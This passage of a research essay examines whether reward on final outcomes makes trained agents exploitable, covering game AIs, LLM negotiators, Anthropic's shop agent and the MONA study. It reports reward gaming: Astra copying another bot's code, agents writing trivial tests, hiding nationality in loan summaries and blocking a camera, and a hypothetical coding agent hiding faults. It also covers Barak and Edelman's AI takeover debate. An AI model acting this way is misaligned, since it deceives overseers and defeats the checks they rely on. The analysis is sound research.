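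In random positions, TiZero did slightly better than the other players on average. In about 90 percent of the positions that MADRID collected, a nominally weaker player did better than TiZero. In about 70 percent, that player scored against TiZero within 128 time steps (a full game lasts 3,000). These figures may be somewhat too high, because the search keeps whichever position gave the highest regret in only four attempts and so favours positions where TiZero was unlucky.

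Videos of the worst positions showed several kinds of mistake:

- TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside, too close to the opponent's goal to receive the ball legally, and so gave away a free kick. The other players kept the ball and scored.
- It sometimes shot into its own goal without any pressure from an opponent.
- It shot from narrow angles when a small adjustment would have given it a better chance, or ran at the goal instead of passing to a better-placed teammate.
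- Its defenders always sprinted and tried to block an attacker instead of taking the ball. In one case, an attacker walked slowly past three of them and scored.

Most of these are failures of near-term play, since one pass or shot decides the outcome. Some of the positions might never occur in a real match, because an opponent cannot place all the players and the ball wherever it likes. The slow attacker is the most practical exploit, because any opponent can choose to walk.

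Samvelyan and colleagues suggest training TiZero further on the positions they found, but they did not try it. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) includes the football study and a training method called MAESTRO, which keeps a population of opponents and, for each one, a collection of situations that the agent handles badly. The agent then trains on the hardest combinations of opponent and situation. In ordinary self-play, an agent may never meet the opponents or the situations it needs to train on, and MAESTRO addressed both problems in tests on a laser-tag game and a car-racing game.

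## Evidence outside competitive games: shared tasks, traffic and language-model agents

In most of the cases so far, the victim faced an opponent trying to win. Many agents in practical use will instead deal with partners, bystanders and customers. A true parallel to KataGo's defeat would need an agent that is good at its task, learned it from a reward for results, and fails because of something the other party might ordinarily do. Researchers have come close in several settings, but each result fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

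### Partners in a shared task

The usual attack stops working when both agents receive the same reward, because an adversary trained to lower the victim's score can do so by failing at the shared task. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues call this self-sabotage in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025). They illustrate it with a small game in which the victim chooses between A and B, and both agents lose a point whenever the victim's partner plays E. An ordinary adversary always plays E. The victim can't learn anything from this, since no policy would have done better.

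They solve this by requiring the adversary to be rational, meaning that its policy must be a best response to some possible partner, though not necessarily to the victim. Option E is never a best response, so the adversary can't play it. If the victim always plays A, the adversary now plays D, which is the best response to a partner that plays B. This exposes a weakness that the victim can fix by playing A and B half the time each, which earns it at least 0.5 on average with any rational partner.

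In larger games, finding such an adversary takes an extra agent, the manipulator, and a training loop with three steps:

1. The adversary plays with the manipulator and trains only to increase its own reward in those games.
2. The updated adversary plays with the frozen victim, and the program records how badly the victim does.
3. The manipulator changes its own play so that the adversary's next updates will make it a worse partner for the victim.

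The third step works because the program can calculate how a change in the manipulator's play would alter what the adversary learns. The adversary always learns to work well with some partner, and the manipulator determines which one. The adversary also trains briefly with the victim, so that they don't fail merely because they have never played together. In a game where one side's loss is the other's gain, the rationality rule changes nothing, because hurting the victim already benefits the adversary.

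Lauffer and colleagues used this method on an agent trained by self-play in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes in a small kitchen. The agent scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with the adversary. It had learned to move clockwise around its partner, so the two blocked each other when the adversary moved counterclockwise.

Moving counterclockwise is sensible, and a human partner might well do it, so this result meets the condition of ordinary behaviour. But the cook had shown its skill mainly with partners like itself, and it earns points for each dish rather than a single reward at the end.

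The result does show that self-play can leave weaknesses unrepaired in shared tasks. Self-play repairs some weaknesses in competitive games, but in a cooperative game a copy that exposes a weakness lowers its own reward, so both copies learn to avoid the situation. For example, self-play would not push two cooks that both move clockwise to practise the other direction.

Lauffer and colleagues also trained agents in pairs, while manipulators steered them towards different ways of playing. In a kitchen game where one cook has to pass ingredients to the other, these agents worked almost perfectly with any partner. Agents trained by ordinary self-play often scored close to zero with partners trained by another method. The scoring rules were the same for both groups, so the improvement probably came from more varied partners.

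A rational adversary can miss weaknesses too. In a game about collecting matching coins, a self-play agent's reward was 0.98 in training and 0.96 under the basic version of the attack. Its reward fell to 0.16 when the attack instead searched for partners that another agent could work with but the self-play agent could not.

### A third party on the road

An attacker may not need to take part in the victim's task. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained bystanders to make other agents fail. The bystanders were other cars in a driving simulator and, in small StarCraft II battles, soldiers who belonged to neither army.

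A bystander usually can't see the victim's reward, so Peng and colleagues rewarded the bystanders for damage to the victim and delay in its task, which are both visible signs of failure. Because the bystanders also see only part of the scene, a second network uses their partial views to estimate how much each step contributed to the episode's total reward, and learns to make these estimates add up to that total.

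The victims' success rate fell from 100 to 12 percent on a simulated highway and from 72 to 28 percent at an intersection. In four StarCraft battle scenarios, their win rate fell from at least 95 percent to 10 percent or less. Peng and colleagues' summary gives the 10 percent figure for every scenario, which is wrong for the two driving ones.

Three hostile cars faced three victims on the highway and one at the intersection. Three drivers can probably box in one car no matter who is driving it, so a low success rate doesn't prove that the victim made mistakes. But cars trained with an older attack reward lowered success by only about 25 percentage points on the highway and 30 at the intersection, compared with 90 and 45 for the new method, so the presence of hostile cars is not enough to explain the failures. A better test would replace the victim with a careful human or a hand-written driving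 program and measure how often that driver got through.

Retraining had the same drawbacks as in the robot experiments. On one StarCraft map, it raised the victims' win rate against the known bystanders from 0 to 80 percent but lowered their win rate without bystanders from 95 to 35 percent. A more sophisticated defence worked better in a simple one-against-one battle, with the victim winning 82 percent of the time under attack. When Peng and colleagues changed the number of bystanders and retrained them, the victim's win rate fell to 38 percent.

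This study resembles the KataGo case less than the kitchen study does, because its bystanders were trained specifically to cause harm and its intersection victim failed more than a quarter of the time without any attack. Peng and colleagues also did not compare victims trained on different rewards, so their results can't show whether the reward mattered.

### Gaming a reward and being exploited

Developers now train language models with reinforcement learning too. The model answers a question or works through a task, and a program checks the result. In one common method, the model attempts the same task several times, and the training algorithm compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If one attempt in four succeeds and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempt is 0.75 above it and each of the others is 0.25 below.

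Models trained on final outcomes can collect a reward without doing what the designers wanted. This is nearly the opposite of being exploited by someone else, though people often confuse the two.

An incident from October 2026 shows the difference. Lane (2026), in *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had tried to gain an advantage in the StarSkirmish contest by taking a bot written by a human. Each language model in the contest has one hour to write a program that plays StarCraft: Brood War, and may test it in practice matches (Frank, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*). The programs then play each other and established human-written bots. Astra's program was losing to strong opponents, so the model downloaded the code of Stardust, the top-rated human-written bot, to use in place of its own.

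The organiser, Kai McPheeters, noticed and rolled back the run. *스타크래프트 1000판 연패 위기 몰린 GPT-6 아스트라…남의 코드 슬쩍 베끼다 딱 걸렸다* (유, 2026) reports that Astra then improved its own program and finished first among the AI entrants with 51 points, on a scale where Stardust has 100.

No opponent had tricked Astra into doing this, and its score would have gone up if the substitution had worked. By contrast, when KataGo loses a ring of stones, its result gets worse and its opponent gains. The remedies also differ, because a developer can prevent gaming by checking for forbidden shortcuts or changing what earns the reward, whereas KataGo's reward already penalises the loss and KataGo still fails to avoid it.

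유 attributes the cheating to a reward for maximising the win rate, but gives no source. The contest's scoring rules are known, but the rewards OpenAI used to train Astra are not. The incident is therefore weak evidence about final-outcome rewards, and no evidence about whether opponents can exploit Astra.

The two failures can also occur together. Suppose a company trains a sales agent on customer ratings, and a customer offers a top rating in return for free goods. If the agent agrees, the customer exploits the company while the agent's reward goes up. The agent's reward doesn't count the lost goods, which the company cares about, just as AlphaGo's reward didn't count the points it gave away when it didn't need them.

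### Bargaining agents trained on the final deal

Negotiation is a good place to look for exploitation, because both sides want something and a program can calculate who did better. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a language model as a buyer. When a deal closes, the buyer receives

reward = (budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

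If the budget is $50, the seller's cost is $30 and they agree on $35, the buyer's reward is 15/20, or 0.75. The buyer gets 0 if there is no deal and −1 if it offers more than its budget. Neither side knows the other's limit.

The seller was a frozen copy of the same model, Qwen3-30B, just as KataGo was frozen in Wang and colleagues' attack. In completed deals, the buyer captured 24 percent of the gap between its budget and the seller's cost before training and 84 percent afterwards, so the seller gave up most of what it could have earned. It would probably have given up more if the researchers had not blocked every reply in which it went below its own cost. They did this so that the buyer would not learn to exploit such errors.

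The buyer also did well against a seller it had never faced, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It earned 0.41, while GPT-5.4 in the buyer's role earned 0.18. The buyer therefore seems to be simply a better negotiator, unlike the adversary that beat KataGo, which was useless against most other players.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether hostile sellers could put the buyer off. They instructed the seller to plead desperately, to threaten and insult the buyer, or to refuse nearly every offer. These are the average rewards:

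| Seller's manner | Trained buyer | GPT-5.4 with high reasoning | GPT-5.4 without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.766 | 0.402 | 0.354 |
| Begging | 0.695 | 0.380 | 0.345 |
| Insulting | 0.499 | 0.126 | 0.089 |
| Unyielding | 0.117 | −0.001 | −0.019 |

The trained buyer did best in every row, which is some evidence that training on outcomes can make an agent harder to pressure. But the sellers were following instructions and had not been trained to find the buyer's weaknesses. The patched KataGo also did well against simple opponents with fixed rules, but a trained adversary then beat it almost every time. The low reward in the last row doesn't necessarily show a weakness, because no buyer can earn much from a seller who refuses nearly everything.

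Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, found that a good average can hide dependence on a particular opponent. They trained language models of four sizes as sellers negotiating contracts with seven to ten terms, with two OpenAI models as buyers. They then tested the sellers against two new buyers, OpenAI's later model GPT-5.6-Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

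One version of the smallest seller, trained at ten times the standard learning rate, improved on average but scored 0.175 higher against Terra than against Sonnet, on a scale from −0.3 to 1. For the other versions of that size, the difference was between 0.03 and 0.08. This version had apparently adapted to buyers from one model family, though two test buyers are too few to rule out other explanations. It had also started leaking fragments of its formatted offers into its messages.

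The reward in this study has a weakness of its own, because it makes even the worst possible contract better for the seller than no deal. The seller gets between 0 and 1 for a deal, depending on the terms, and −0.3 for no deal, minus small penalties for bad formatting and long talks. A seller that understood its reward perfectly should therefore accept the worst terms from a buyer that never gave way. Liu and colleagues' buyer doesn't have this problem, because walking away earns it 0, the same as paying its full budget. Tabacof and Joglekar did not train a buyer to refuse all concessions, so we don't know how much one could gain from their sellers.

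### Opponents that learn to exploit a language model

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to the attack on KataGo, because the victim is a much larger model than its attacker. The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with about 120 billion. The two models played Trust-and-Split, a game in which players can cooperate or take advantage of each other. As training went on, the small model's reward rose and GPT-OSS-120B's fell. A similar attack worked on GPT-5 nano, another OpenAI model.

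The same attack failed against an agent trained with Advantage Alignment. That agent plays tit for tat, cooperating with partners that cooperate and retaliating against those that don't. The attacker learned to cooperate because that worked best against this agent.

This contrast suggests a fairly simple explanation for the successful attacks. A player that stays generous whatever its partner does will lose to anyone who notices, so the attacker may not have needed to find anything as obscure as the ring of stones in Go. The parallel with the Go result would be closer if the small model also did badly against players that GPT-OSS-120B does well against. We can't attribute the victims' losses to a final-outcome reward, because they had not trained for this game and OpenAI has not published the full set of rewards it used for them.

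Other researchers have measured exploitability directly in games simple enough to have a known solution. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Both players have to randomise, as in rock-paper-scissors.

The game becomes harder when the prizes are unequal. Suppose the matching player wins 3 for a match on heads but only 1 for a match on tails. The other player should choose heads a quarter of the time, which holds the matching player to an average of 0.75. If the other player chooses heads half the time, the matching player can average 1.5, twice as much, by always playing heads.

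*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) calculated this kind of gain for six recent models. The researcher used half of each model's replies to choose the opponent's best action and the other half to measure how well that action did. In some trials, the models also had access to a tool that makes random choices:

| Model | Opponent's gain without the tool | Opponent's gain with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56% | 14% |
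| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 26% | −2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 4% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 22% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16% | 7% |

An opponent needs only a record of what the model tends to choose to do this. The tool removed most of the gain, which suggests that much of the problem comes from the models' difficulty in choosing randomly. A clear gain remained for some models, including Nemotron and Gemma, so they seem to have chosen the wrong odds as well. The researcher settled on this analysis after reading the models' replies, so it is exploratory. It also compares finished models whose training differs in many ways, so it can't show which part of the training made them predictable.

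*Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) does track exploitability during training. It studies two language models in five small games, including an auction, two bargaining games and the three-card poker game described earlier. The models first learned to imitate example play, then trained by reinforcement learning against three pools of opponents.

Imitation raised exploitability in five of the ten combinations of model and game, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. These results are more mixed than the study's conclusion that imitation made the models more exploitable in most cases. The reinforcement learning that followed lowered exploitability in six combinations and raised it in two. After both stages, the models were less exploitable than the originals in five combinations and more exploitable in four.

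In one bargaining game, imitation raised the Gemma model's exploitability from 0.06 to 6.03, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 0.14. So reinforcement learning does not always make a model easier to exploit. But the method changed both the reward and the opponents, and any improvement could have come from either.

### A shop that customers could talk round

Anthropic had a version of its model Claude, called Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. In the first phase, described in *Project Vend* (2025), employees persuaded Claudius to sell them tungsten cubes and other goods at a substantial loss. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, which had made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully.

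For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, such as a record of what it had paid for each item. It also made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The shop mostly stopped losing money, and Claudius became much better at dealing with customers who acted in good faith.

Claudius remained easy to manipulate. During a vote to name a new manager, one employee claimed that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name. Claudius believed this without evidence, then announced that another employee was now the actual head of the business. Others tried to buy gold bars below the market price. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system, they talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and its entire stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

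The manager was a second AI agent that Anthropic added to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items halved. But the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic points out that the manager ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots.

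These customers used only conversation, as anyone could have, so the shop is as good an example of ordinary behaviour as the kitchen. It is a poor example of an agent trained on outcomes, because Anthropic did not train Claudius to run a shop or reward it for profit. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the model to be helpful, which led it to make decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. If that is right, the giveaways resemble the case of the sales agent with the customer ratings. The false vote looks more like misjudgement, since Claudius accepted a claim it had no reason to believe.

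A later experiment shows why an agent that gains an advantage over another isn't always exploiting it. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold the real belongings of 69 employees. In two of the four versions of the market, a random half of the employees had Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent, and the rest had Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model.

For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. The people represented by Haiku did not notice, and rated their deals just as fair as those represented by Opus did. Employees who told their agents to bargain aggressively got no significant advantage.

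This matters to anyone who relies on such an agent, but it only shows a stronger player beating a weaker one. A weak negotiator that consistently beat Opus and lost to everyone else would be evidence of an exploit.

### Does more reasoning help?

Many language models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which is loosely comparable to KataGo searching more positions before a move. Searching more positions helped KataGo against the cyclic attack but did not stop it.

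In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 earned slightly more (0.02 to 0.05) with high reasoning than with none, whatever the seller's manner. But reasoning did not make the model less sensitive to pressure. When the seller changed from neutral to insulting, its earnings fell by 0.28 with reasoning and 0.27 without. When the seller changed from neutral to unyielding, they fell by 0.40 with reasoning and 0.37 without.

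Reasoning had mixed effects on other models facing the neutral seller. It raised DeepSeek-V3.1's reward from 0.26 to 0.32 but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's from 0.29 to 0.23. Liu and colleagues found that reasoning models closed many deals but captured much less of the available gain than the trained buyer. Reasoning seems to have helped them more in reaching agreements than in getting a good price.

None of these sellers had trained to defeat a reasoning model. The small model in Trust-and-Split did train against its victims, but both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 nano were set to low reasoning effort. A stronger test would train a new opponent at each of several higher effort settings, since an opponent that fails when its victim reasons more may succeed again after further training.

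## Is the final-outcome reward the cause?

The agents described so far had different rewards, opponents and kinds of training, and all of them failed in some way:

| Agent | Reward | Training opponents | Tree search | Failure | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Result | Human games, then itself | Yes | Misjudged the fight after Lee Sedol's wedge | Less reliance on human games; later versions judged the known errors correctly |
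| Leela Chess Zero | Result | Itself | Yes | Aimless moves in won endings | Exact endgame results; a small bonus for shorter wins |
| KataGo | Result and score | Itself | Yes | Loses rings of stones | Extra positions; new attacks still worked |
| Nim agents | Result | Itself | Yes | Wrong moves, especially on large boards | A lookup table beat the network on the small board |
| Simulated robots | Dense at first, then mostly result | Older versions of the opponent | No | Fell over near an opponent lying down | Retraining; a new adversary still won |
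| One-on-one Dota 2 bot | Dense, plus winning | Mostly itself | No | Lured creeps, an early magic wand | New item choices and more self-play |
| OpenAI Five | Dense, plus winning | Itself and older versions | No | Teams that avoided large fights | None reported |
| AlphaStar | Result, with a penalty for unhuman play | A league | No | Some uncommon strategies | Exploiters with specific goals |
| Street Fighter agents | Dense, plus winning | Varied by method | No | Lost 88 to 100 percent of games to exploiters | Populations of opponents; little change |
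| TiZero (football) | Result and extra rewards | Itself | No | Offside passes, own goals | Proposed but not tried |
| Overcooked cook | Points per dish | Itself | No | Blocked by a partner moving the other way | More varied partners |

Five of the eleven had dense rewards throughout training: the one-on-one Dota 2 bot, OpenAI Five, the Street Fighter agents, TiZero and the cook. So an agent can be exploitable without a final-outcome reward. Such a reward could still make weaknesses more common or easier to find. The table can't show whether it does, because it lists only agents that failed, and those with different rewards also differ in other ways. For example, the four board-game agents all use tree search, and none of the five with dense rewards does.

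### Why the reward is a plausible cause

A win or a loss gives an agent at most one bit of information about a whole game. In the browser game Generals.io, two players expand their armies across a grid, see only the area around their own cells, and win by capturing the opponent's base. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports that self-play games last about 730 turns on average, so a final-outcome reward scores all of those turns with a single result.

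In practice, the final result affects how early moves are graded mostly through the agent's own value estimate. Straka and colleagues grade a move by how the value estimate changes over the following turns, with each turn weighted 0.9 times as much as the one before. A result 50 turns later therefore has a direct weight of 0.9^50, or about half a percent. This works well if the value estimate is accurate, but if it is too high for some kind of dangerous position, the careless moves that lead there look harmless.

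The reward also gives no credit for sound local play that doesn't affect the result. Many turns of self-play in Generals.io come from games that one side has already won, and the agent learns almost nothing from them. A mistake that endangered the win would still affect the reward, but only if the opponent punished it, and in self-play the opponent has the same blind spots. KataGo similarly loses its rings of stones in games it seems to be winning easily.

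The best direct evidence that the final-outcome reward causes these failures comes from an earlier Generals.io agent. In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) trained it to imitate strong human players and then improved it by self-play. When they rewarded it only for winning, it became too aggressive. It spent most of its time gathering an army and attacking, and experienced players who defended well could hold it off. Straka and Schmid then added a dense reward for having more land, soldiers and castles than the opponent. The resulting agent took fewer risks and won 71.9 percent of 2,000 games against the agent without the dense reward.

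Straka and Schmid call the aggressive strategy exploitable, but they don't report training an adversary against either agent. An agent that loses to people who defend well may be weak rather than exploitable.

### What perfect training would achieve

Go, chess and the other two-player contests are zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose self-play reaches a point where neither side can do better by changing its policy. Call the policies π and b. The average result v(π, b) then equals v*, the value of the game under perfect play. Since b is already the best reply to π, any other opponent b′ can do no better:

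v(π, b′) ≥ v(π, b) = v*

No opponent can push π's expected outcome below v*, so π's exploitability is zero. An agent that had fully learned to win would therefore be safe from exploitation, however rarely it received a reward. An agent that had fully learned to maximize a dense reward could still be exploitable, for example if the reward valued captured chess pieces too highly.

This is a strong argument against blaming the reward for KataGo's defeats, since that reward already penalises losing a ring.

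However, the proof holds only for two players with opposite interests. In shared tasks and negotiations, an agent could reach such a stable point and still be vulnerable to a new partner, as the clockwise-moving cooks in Overcooked were.

### Dense rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Some dense rewards give more feedback without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved this for extra rewards of the form

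F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s and s′ are the situations before and after a move, and γ is the discount. The potential function Φ gives each situation a number, such as the size of a player's lead. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had proved a similar result in 1975.

Take an episode of three steps that passes through situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, with a reward of z on the last step. After discounting, the rewards are:

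- Step 1: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- Step 2: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- Step 3: γ²z + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

When we add them up, the terms with Φ(s₁) and Φ(s₂) cancel. If the designer sets Φ to 0 at the end of every episode, the total is γ²z − Φ(s₀). Without the extra rewards, it would be γ²z. The difference depends only on the starting situation, which the agent can't change, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and the best policy doesn't change.

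For example, if γ is 1 and the four potentials are 0, 0.5, −0.2 and 0, the extra rewards are +0.5, −0.7 and +0.2, which add up to zero. An agent that gains land and later loses it also loses the extra reward it got for gaining it.

The cancellation works against any opponent. In a two-player game, a player's best reply to each opponent therefore stays the same, and so do the unexploitable policies.

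*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that any added reward that isn't potential-based may make a worse policy score best, unless the designer knows more about the task. For example, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle got a reward for moving towards its goal but no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles and collect the reward on every lap. With a potential-based reward and no discount, a lap that ends where it began adds no reward in total.

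Even a potential-based reward can change what an agent learns, because real agents don't find the best policy. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains this effect by showing that a learner given these extra rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose value estimates start higher by the potential Φ.

Suppose a move raises Φ from 0.2 to 0.6, there is no discount, and each update moves an estimate halfway to its target. The learner with the extra reward starts with estimates of 0. Its target is the extra reward of 0.4, so its estimate rises by 0.2. The other learner starts with an estimate of 0.2 for this move and 0.6 for what follows. Its target is 0.6, so its estimate also rises by 0.2.

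The extra reward therefore works like a first guess about which positions are good. With unlimited experience, the agent would correct any errors in the guess, so its quality would eventually stop mattering. With limited training, the guess influences which moves the agent tries, and so which positions it learns about. If the agent uses a neural network, correcting its estimate for one position also changes its estimates for others.

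An agent's own value estimate V plays a similar role. Straka and colleagues base their grading of moves on r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward. This is a shaped reward with V as the potential. So an agent trained on final outcomes does get feedback along the way, but it has to produce that feedback itself, and errors in V make the feedback misleading.

### Direct comparisons of the two rewards

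Straka and colleagues (2026) trained an agent without dense rewards or human games to imitate. It played only against its current self and received a reward of +1 or −1 at the end of each game. An untrained agent moving at random almost never finds the opponent's base, so they first placed the bases 2 to 6 cells apart, then widened the distance in stages to between 17 and 28 cells. Training took seven days on four graphics processors.

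The agent then played on the game's public server for two months and ranked first in all ten weekly standings. It beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18. An agent rewarded only for wins can therefore avoid the earlier agent's excessive aggression, though the new agent also had a different network and much more training.

Straka and colleagues also compared the two rewards, with four training runs for each. After 24 hours, the agents with the shaped reward led by 150 Elo points on average, enough to win about 70 percent of games. After 48 hours, the lead was 90 points, enough to win about 63 percent, and the best agent trained on results alone was rated above two of the four shaped ones. They expect the lead to shrink further with more training. That would fit the theory, since both rewards have the same best policy and the first guess matters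 less as the agent gains experience.

This is the best-controlled comparison of the two rewards so far, but it measures only playing strength. The earlier comparisons by Bansal and colleagues with simulated robots and by Berner and colleagues in Dota 2 have the same limitation. Li and colleagues note that the weights in their dense reward for Street Fighter control how aggressive an agent becomes. A dense reward could therefore replace one exploitable habit with another.

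As of December 2026, no published study seems to have trained the same agent once with a final-outcome reward and once with a different reward, then measured how easily new adversaries beat each version.

### Other possible causes

More evidence supports narrow experience as a cause, including the Dota 2 bot's loss to an early magic wand and the improvement in Lauffer and colleagues' cooks after more varied training. Tseng and colleagues suspect the same cause in Go. For the 2025 Generals.io agent, training against a population of opponents helped about as much as changing the reward had. The version with this training won 70.2 percent of its games against the version with only the shaped reward.

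Varied opponents don't always help, though. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) studies agents for a card game in which players race to get rid of their cards. With one learning algorithm, agents that trained against their current selves won 90.1, 64.8 and 43.5 percent of games in three tests, while those that trained against saved earlier versions won 88.7, 61.6 and 40.6 percent. Earlier versions add variety, but they are also easier to beat. This study, too, measured strength rather than exploitability. Li and colleagues did train exploiters in Street Fighter, and found that training against a population of opponents made agents stronger but not noticeably harder to exploit.

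The reward and the agent's experience are also hard to separate, because the reward influences which positions come up in self-play. For example, two overly aggressive agents give each other little practice against a patient defender.

The network clearly matters in Nim, where a lookup table did better with the same reward. In Go, the transformer test showed only that convolution can't be the whole explanation.

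Freezing the victim makes an attack easier by preventing the victim from correcting its mistakes, but it doesn't create those mistakes. Gleave and colleagues' robots corrected theirs when they could train against a known adversary.

So far, the final-outcome reward looks like a contributing cause at most. Narrow experience and poor generalisation explain more of the cases, including those with dense rewards. A final-outcome reward may make both problems worse, since it gives the network little information about which move was wrong.

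### Rewarding steps that an overseer approves of

If final outcomes were the problem, one remedy would be to judge each step on its own merits. At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested one such method, *MONA*, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

An ordinary agent learns to maximise the sum of its present and later rewards. A MONA agent learns to maximise only the reward for the current step, which has two parts:

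reward = immediate reward + approval

An overseer sets the approval by judging how useful the action looks for the rest of the task, without seeing the outcome. Unlike potential-based shaping, this approval changes which action is best. Shaping terms cancel because the agent adds them up over the whole episode, whereas a MONA agent considers only one step.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks:

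- **Programming.** A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. It got one reward for correct tests and another for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on separate, more thorough tests. The MONA agent had a lower measured reward and wrote better programs.
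- **Loans.** The same model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer perfectly. The ordinary agent learned to hide it in the tone of the summary, describing an English applicant more negatively than an otherwise identical Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its accuracy fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not change.
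- **Boxes.** An agent in a small grid world earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw this happen. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box so that it could score with two. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

The approval must not depend on outcomes. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing the approval on the decision a frozen model made from the summary. The agent went back to hiding the nationality because this led the frozen model to better decisions.

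In all three tasks, the ordinary agent increased its reward by doing something its designers didn't want. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish this from a failure to generalise to new situations, and they describe the reward in Go as perfectly specified. KataGo's trouble with rings is a failure to generalise. MONA removes the incentive to set up undeserved later rewards, but KataGo has no such incentive here because it gains nothing by losing a ring. No one tried to defeat the agent in these experiments, so they give no evidence about exploitability.

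Approval might still help KataGo in a different way, since a competent player could disapprove whenever it left a ring in danger. But the overseer can only judge positions that come up in training, and rings rarely do. KataGo would probably also become weaker. In game 2 against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's move 37 looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained on human approval would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn.

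### Barak and Edelman on short-term and long-term goals

Barak and Edelman make a broader argument about time horizons in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They doubt that AI systems will take control from humanity by making plans too deep for people to follow. They argue that this would require AIs with long-term goals to be the only powerful AIs in several key areas. Otherwise, even if someone built a powerful AI with long-term goals, people could keep up by using AIs with short-term goals, such as designing a bridge or writing a program.

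Barak and Edelman give several reasons to doubt this second condition. One is that the world is hard to predict, so beyond some horizon a brilliant planner barely outperforms a simple rule, as with weather forecasts. They also cite test scores of Swedish men, in which the heads of large companies averaged about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and doctors about 1.2. The scores are weak evidence because, as a commenter on their post pointed out, companies also choose leaders for other qualities, which lowers the leaders' average score even if intelligence always helps.

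Another reason is that if each step carries some risk of reaching a dead end, the chance of ever getting a useful final-outcome reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. With a 1 percent risk per step, an agent gets through 100 steps 37 percent of the time, but through 730 steps less than 0.1 percent of the time.

Yet the Generals.io agent learned from results alone in games of about that length. In self-play, one player wins when the other loses, so every finished game produces a reward. Starting the bases close together also made early games easier to finish. Both methods rely on a simulator that can be restarted at will. Barak and Edelman make the same point about chess and say that it doesn't hold for the real world. Their claim therefore seems sound for tasks that nobody can simulate, but it doesn't establish a general limit on learning from final outcomes.

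Their distinction also differs from the one between final and dense rewards. They count winning a chess game as a short-term goal, so KataGo's goal of winning at Go is short-term too, but that did not make KataGo hard to exploit. In the discussion of the post, Barak mentioned the attack on Go programs as an example of how a learned measure can fail when something optimises against it.

Vanessa Kosoy objected that unpredictability doesn't rule out long-term advantages, because resources and technology can keep growing for a very long time. Barak replied that simple rules capture the predictable part of such trends, and that complex strategies are more sensitive to the noise that remains. Kosoy's objection seems strong to the extent that a planner can influence those trends, not just forecast them.

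Barak and Edelman also suggest that people could extract useful short-term parts from AIs with long-term goals. Edelman conceded in a comment on *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that this would probably be extremely hard. According to a note at the top, the post fits Barak's views better than Edelman's.

Another commenter described how short-term outcome rewards could produce long-term goals. Suppose a company rewards a coding agent for how well its software seems to work in the first hour. The agent may learn to hide faults. If the company later discovers the faults and penalises the agent, it may learn to hide only those that nobody will ever discover, which requires it to care about a much longer period. This would be a serious problem, but the agent is again gaming its reward, which wouldn't explain why an agent misjudges a fight it is trying to win.

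### An experiment that could settle the question

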